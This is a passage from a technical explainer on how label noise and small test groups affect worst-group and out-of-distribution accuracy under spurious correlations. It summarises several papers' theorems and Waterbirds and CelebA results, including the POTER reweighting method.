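Even with perfect labels, a small test group gives a rough estimate of accuracy. If a network's true accuracy on blond men is 90%, its measured accuracy on the 180 in the CelebA test set has a standard error of 2.2 points, so it would usually fall between about 86% and 94%. At the same true accuracy, the standard error for the 2,480 blond women is 0.6 points.

The margins in published tables usually leave out the error that comes from testing on a small sample. Jo and colleagues list one method's worst-group accuracy on CelebA as 89.4% plus or minus 0.2. That margin reflects how much the accuracy changes when the network is retrained and tested on the same images. A different sample of 180 men would typically change the accuracy by more than two points. When two methods are tested on the same men, part of this sampling error cancels out, so the difference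 between their accuracies is more reliable than either accuracy alone.

The lowest of several measured group accuracies tends to underestimate the true worst-group accuracy, because the minimum tends to select a group whose measured accuracy is low by chance. The Waterbirds validation set has 133 waterbirds on each background. If a network's true accuracy is 90% on both groups, the lower of the two measured accuracies will be about 88.5% on average, which makes the gap between average and worst-group accuracy look larger than it is.

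Wrong labels also affect scores less predictably when the test group is small. If 10% of recorded blond men are not blond, a test set of 180 contains 18 of them on average, but 12 or 24 would not be unusual. A classifier that always recognizes blond hair would score 93% with 12 wrong labels and 87% with 24. A larger test set would bring the score closer to 90%, but not to 100%, because the new images would contain the same share of wrong labels. One person could recheck the labels of the existing 180 men in an afternoon.

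## How training on noisy labels turns the two accuracies against each other

Unlike wrong test labels, which distort only a model's score, wrong training labels damage the model itself, and the damage remains when the model is tested on clean labels. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that this damage can reverse the usual relation between accuracy on the training distribution and accuracy on shifted data.

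Across many datasets, models with higher accuracy on new examples from the training distribution (in-distribution accuracy, another name for average accuracy) usually also have higher accuracy on data from elsewhere (out-of-distribution accuracy). Out-of-distribution accuracy is only sometimes a good substitute for worst-group accuracy.

### Coloured digits and satellite images

In their first experiment, Sanyal and colleagues flipped a share of the labels in Colored MNIST and trained networks of different widths until they fitted every training label, including the flipped ones. The test images had correct labels, and the colour agreed with the label in only 10% of them. Networks with higher in-distribution accuracy also did better on these images when there was little label noise, but did worse than the other networks when there was more.

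The inverse relation must come from training, because the test labels are clean and the frontier calculated earlier for noisy Colored MNIST doesn't apply. Nine tenths of the test images belong to the minority groups, so overall test accuracy is a fair substitute for worst-group accuracy. A network with 100% accuracy on the majority and 60% on the minority would score 64% overall.

The second experiment used satellite images of five kinds of object. In 90% of the training images, the kind of object had a fixed pairing with a region of the world, so the region was a spurious feature. Sanyal and colleagues then added label noise with a probability of 50%. The task remains learnable at that rate because, if half the labels are wrong and the errors are spread evenly over the other four categories, the right label is still four times as common as any particular wrong one.

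They fine-tuned about 400 pretrained networks, varying the architecture, width, learning rate and weight decay.

| Training labels | Fit to the training labels | Relation between the two accuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Complete | Positive |
| Noisy | Complete | Inverse |
| Noisy | Incomplete | Positive, but weaker than with clean labels |

The networks in the last row were stopped early, regularized more strongly or narrower. When Sanyal and colleagues kept the noise but removed the pairing of objects with regions, the two accuracies were almost unrelated. So in this dataset, the inverse relation required noisy labels, a spurious correlation and a network that fit the training data completely.

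The satellite test is a much weaker guide to worst-group accuracy. Its images come from a later period than the training images, and its mix of regions doesn't follow the artificial pairing. A network could lose accuracy because the places had changed or because it had relied on the region, and a single test score doesn't separate the two causes.

### Three conditions on a linear classifier

Sanyal and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the error under a shift. They divide the input into signal features, which determine the true class, and nuisance features, which are irrelevant to it. The shift changes only the nuisance features. Suppose the trained classifier gives nonzero weight to $m$ of them. The theorem has three conditions:

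1. Each of these weights has an absolute value between $\tau$ and $M$, so none is negligible.
2. On average, weighted by the size of the weights, the shift moves the nuisance features by at least $\gamma$ in the direction that lowers the score.
3. The largest score $C$ of any input that the classifier calls positive is at most $\tau\gamma m$.

The shift then turns a positive prediction into a negative one with probability at least

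$$1 - e^{-\Gamma}, \qquad \Gamma = \frac{m\,(\tau\gamma - C/m)^2}{2\sigma^2 M^2},$$

where $\sigma$ measures how much the shift varies in each feature. Many small changes add up. Their combined effect on the score grows in proportion to $m$, while the random variation around it grows only with $\sqrt{m}$.

For example, suppose an input has a score of 1, the largest score, and every nuisance weight has magnitude 0.1. The shift moves each feature by 0.25 on average in the direction opposite to its weight's sign, with normally distributed variation of standard deviation 0.5.

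| Nuisance features used | Mean score after the shift | Actual error | Error guaranteed by the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5 | 1% | none, since condition 3 fails |
| 40 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| 60 | −0.5 | 90% | 57% |
| 100 | −1.5 | 99.9% | 99% |

Label noise increases the number and size of the weights a classifier puts on nuisance features. The signal features predict the true class, so the classifier can fit a wrong label only by using nuisance features that happen to distinguish the mislabeled example.

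This is also why more data can lower accuracy under the shift. In a simulation with one signal feature, 299 nuisance features and 20% label noise, a training set of 300 examples has about 60 wrong labels, and one of 1,000 has about 200. As the training set grew, the classifier used more nuisance features and gave them more weight. In-distribution accuracy rose because the classifier also learned the signal better, but accuracy under the shift fell. Without label noise, both accuracies rose.

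Once a linear model has far more training examples than weights, it can no longer fit the wrong labels, and its nuisance weights average out towards zero. A large network has enough weights to keep memorizing wrong labels on much larger datasets.

The second condition is the most questionable. Sanyal and colleagues built the simulated shift from the trained weights, moving each nuisance feature by 0.25 against the sign of its weight. They argue that partial alignment with the worst possible direction is enough, and the inverse relation did persist when the shift was within 45 degrees of that direction. The relation gradually became positive as the angle approached 90 degrees. But in 299 dimensions, a random direction is nearly always within about ten degrees of perpendicular to the weights, so a shift unrelated to the classifier would rarely do this much harm.

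The spurious feature is different, because in the minority groups it always predicts the wrong label. The important question for worst-group accuracy is therefore whether noisy labels make a classifier rely more on that feature.

### How noise reduces the advantage of the core feature

They do, according to Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*. They study linear classifiers with more weights than training examples, in which the core feature determines the true class. The spurious feature agrees with the true class in a share $\gamma$ of the $n$ examples, and a share $\eta$ of the labels is then flipped at random. (This $\gamma$ has nothing to do with the one in the previous theorem.)

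A classifier that follows the core feature has to memorize only the flipped examples, $\eta n$ in all. One that follows the spurious feature has to memorize the flipped majority examples and the unflipped minority examples, which is $n[\gamma\eta + (1-\gamma)(1-\eta)]$. The difference is

$$n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta).$$

| Labels flipped (1,000 examples, $\gamma = 0.95$) | Memorized with the core feature | Memorized with the spurious feature | Difference |
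|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 10% | 100 | 140 | 40 |
| 25% | 250 | 275 | 25 |
| 40% | 400 | 410 | 10 |

Gradient descent favours small weights, as it does on clean data, and memorizing an example takes additional weight. If the core rule itself needs larger weights than the spurious rule, its only advantage is that it leaves fewer examples to memorize, and noise reduces that advantage. Qiao and Low prove that with high probability the spurious solution has the smaller total norm if

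$$\|w_{\text{core}}\|^2 - \|w_{\text{sp}}\|^2 \;\ge\; C\,n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta),$$

where the left side compares the weights that the two rules need before any memorization, and $C$ is the average cost of memorizing one example.

The factor $(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)$ is also how much more accurately the core feature predicts the recorded label than the spurious feature does. It is positive for any noise rate below 50%, so the classifier with the best average accuracy still relies on the core feature, and the harm from label noise comes from fitting a finite sample.

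In the simulation, the spurious feature agreed with the true class in 99% of 1,000 training examples. With clean labels, the classifier was almost perfect on the minority. As label noise increased, its error rose much more on the minority than on the majority. Because the minority was so small, the extra errors there would hardly change the average. The noise harms the two accuracies unequally, which is not strictly a trade-off because neither improves.

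Qiao and Low also found that more data reduced all the errors. This seems to contradict Sanyal and colleagues, but the two papers use different tests. In Qiao and Low's test, the nuisance features have the same distribution in every group, so memorized noise does no systematic harm. Sanyal and colleagues shift those features at test time. Waterbirds and CelebA are closer to Qiao and Low's test because worst-group accuracy concerns a change in the mix of groups, so more data of the same kind should help there.

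Qiao and Low flipped 10% of the training labels in two datasets of real photographs, Waterbirds and CelebA, and gave every method the group labels. ERM's worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 61.4% on Waterbirds and from 88.1% to 63.1% on CelebA. With the noisy labels, Group DRO scored within a point of ERM on both.

They had expected some methods to resist noise better. Invariant risk minimization, which seeks features whose best classifier is the same in every training environment, adds a penalty that reverses the gradient once a prediction becomes too confident. This resembles margin control, and on Colored MNIST it prevented networks from memorizing wrong labels. But on Waterbirds and CelebA it had no clear advantage over ERM.

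One explanation they offer is that pretrained networks need few training steps and so memorize less noise. This does not fit well with a 25-point fall. Another possible cause is that this version of ERM weights the groups equally. About six of the 56 waterbirds over land would have flipped labels, and each of those images counts as much as 62 landbirds over land.

### Noise in the core feature and in the spurious one

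Random flips make both features worse guides to the label. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, vary the two kinds of noise separately. Core noise is the part of the label that the core feature cannot explain, and spurious noise is the variation in the spurious feature that the label does not explain. In their linear regression model with unlimited data, the predictor with the lowest training loss gives the core feature a share

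$$\alpha = \frac{\eta_{\text{spu}}^2}{\eta_{\text{core}}^2 + \eta_{\text{spu}}^2}$$

of the total weight, where the $\eta$'s are the standard deviations of the two noises. If the core noise is twice as large as the spurious noise, the share is only 20%.

This limits what last-layer retraining can repair. If a network's internal features mix the core and spurious features in these proportions, retraining has to scale up the small core part, which also scales up the noise from the spurious part. Ye, Zou and Zhang prove that when the core noise is smaller than the spurious noise, the error after retraining is at most $1 + \eta_{\text{core}}^2/\eta_{\text{spu}}^2$ times the best possible. When the core noise is much larger, the error can be many times the best possible.

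Their method first extracts the main directions of variation from a pretrained network's features without using labels. It then freezes these and trains the remaining features with ERM. On Waterbirds, they flipped labels so that the background still agreed with 95% of the recorded labels. All the methods below retrained the last layer on noisy labels and were tested on clean ones.

| Labels flipped | ERM (average / worst group) | Freeze then Train (average / worst group) |
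|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.3% / 95.0% | 94.9% / 94.5% |
| 6% | 91.3% / 90.8% | 92.9% / 92.8% |
| 10% | 89.4% / 87.6% | 92.9% / 92.4% |

With 6% of labels flipped, the background predicted the recorded label slightly better than the bird did, and ERM training already made the features worse than the pretrained ones it started from. On a dataset that stacks an object photo on top of a handwritten digit, training raised accuracy by up to 6.7 points when the core noise was smaller and lowered it by up to 12 points when the core noise was larger.

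Average and worst-group accuracy fall together in this table, and the better method raises both. This is partly because Ye, Zou and Zhang average over the evenly split test set and define groups by background alone, since groups based on possibly wrong labels would mean little. Still, ERM's results at 10% noise were clearly below what is achievable with the same photographs and labels.

### Inverse relations without added noise

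Label noise is not the only cause of an inverse relation between the two accuracies. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found this relation on several datasets without adding noise. Their main example is Camelyon17, a set of microscope images of tissue in which the test images come from a different hospital. They retrained the last layer of ten pretrained networks, using ten random seeds for each, and measured accuracy after each of ten passes through the data. For nearly all the networks, longer training slightly raised in-distribution accuracy and lowered accuracy on images from the new hospital.

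Training sets of 24 classifiers with a penalty that pushed each one to rely on different features made the pattern much clearer. These classifiers covered a wider range of accuracies, and some had lower in-distribution accuracy and higher out-of-distribution accuracy than any ERM classifier.

They also found inverse relations on four of five other datasets. One was Waterbirds, where they compared in-distribution accuracy with worst-group accuracy across training methods, random seeds and stopping times. Camelyon17 doesn't directly measure worst-group accuracy, because a new hospital brings a new kind of image rather than a new mix of familiar groups.

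Earlier large studies seem to contradict this trade-off. Miller and colleagues reported a nearly universal positive relation in 2021. Wenzel and colleagues later fine-tuned many architectures on many datasets and found several patterns, but never an inverse one. One explanation is that most benchmarks contain only mild shifts, in which few features become misleading.

Teney and colleagues think the choice of models also hid the pattern. Many studies keep only the version of each model with the highest in-distribution accuracy, which excludes versions that are more robust but less accurate in-distribution. When Teney and colleagues kept only the models from the tenth pass and plotted all ten networks together, the inverse relation in their own results disappeared. The points formed a vertical line because in-distribution accuracies were similar while accuracies on data from the new hospital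 varied widely.

Pooling results from different networks can even reverse the apparent relation between the two accuracies. Suppose further training takes one network from 90% to 91% in-distribution and from 60% to 58% on shifted data, while a better network goes from 95% to 96% and from 70% to 68%. The two accuracies move in opposite directions within each network, but a plot of all four points slopes upwards. So the earlier studies can be right that better networks tend to do better on both measures, as Izmailov and colleagues found on Waterbirds, even if there is a trade-off within each network.

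It is unclear how common the inverse pattern is, because Teney and colleagues were looking for examples, some of their plots show it only when enlarged, and the penalty is designed to produce unusual classifiers. They also note that the best published methods for Camelyon17 exceed their highest accuracy both in-distribution and out-of-distribution, so their models were not on the frontier of all classifiers.

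### Finding rare examples among wrong labels

Label noise especially hurts methods that identify minority examples by the model's errors. If 10% of the Waterbirds training labels are flipped at random, a model that follows the background disagrees with the labels of about 216 correctly labelled minority birds and about 456 mislabelled majority birds. Giving all of these more weight mostly reinforces wrong labels. In Ye, Zou and Zhang's Waterbirds experiment, Just Train Twice's worst-group accuracy fell from 93.3% to 78.6% at 10% noise, nine points below ERM.

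*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents POTER, a method that weights training images by their pretrained features rather than by a model's errors. POTER compares each training image's features with those of validation images that have the same label, mostly from minority groups, and gives closer matches more weight. It then trains the model once. For example, a landbird over land that is mislabelled "waterbird" gets little weight because it poorly matches real waterbirds over land.

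| Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds | Original labels | 10% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 72.9% | 52.2% |
| AFR (more weight on examples with high loss) | 88.3% | 58.7% | 52.9% |
| KNN-RAD (corrects labels using similar examples) | 91.0% | 82.4% | 68.9% |
| POTER | 90.9% | 89.4% | 85.3% |

The methods ranked similarly on CelebA at 30% noise, where POTER reached 78.2% and group DRO 54.8%. Correcting labels by comparison with similar examples fails badly if the errors are concentrated in the minority groups. When 60% of the minority labels in Waterbirds were flipped, most of a minority example's neighbours were also mislabelled, and KNN-RAD's worst-group accuracy was 7.5%, compared with 78.3% for POTER.

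POTER depends on a validation set with correct class and group labels. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) reports a similar result for another reweighting method, whose worst-group accuracy fell only slightly when up to 40% of the labels in the data it reweights were wrong. The paper recommends spending a limited annotation budget on the small set with group labels. Carefully checking a few hundred images may therefore help the worst group more than cleaning the whole training set.

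It is less certain whether this also reduces the trade-off, because Jo and colleagues give only worst-group accuracies for the noisy labels. On the original CelebA labels, POTER's average accuracy was 91.2%, 3.7 points below ERM's.
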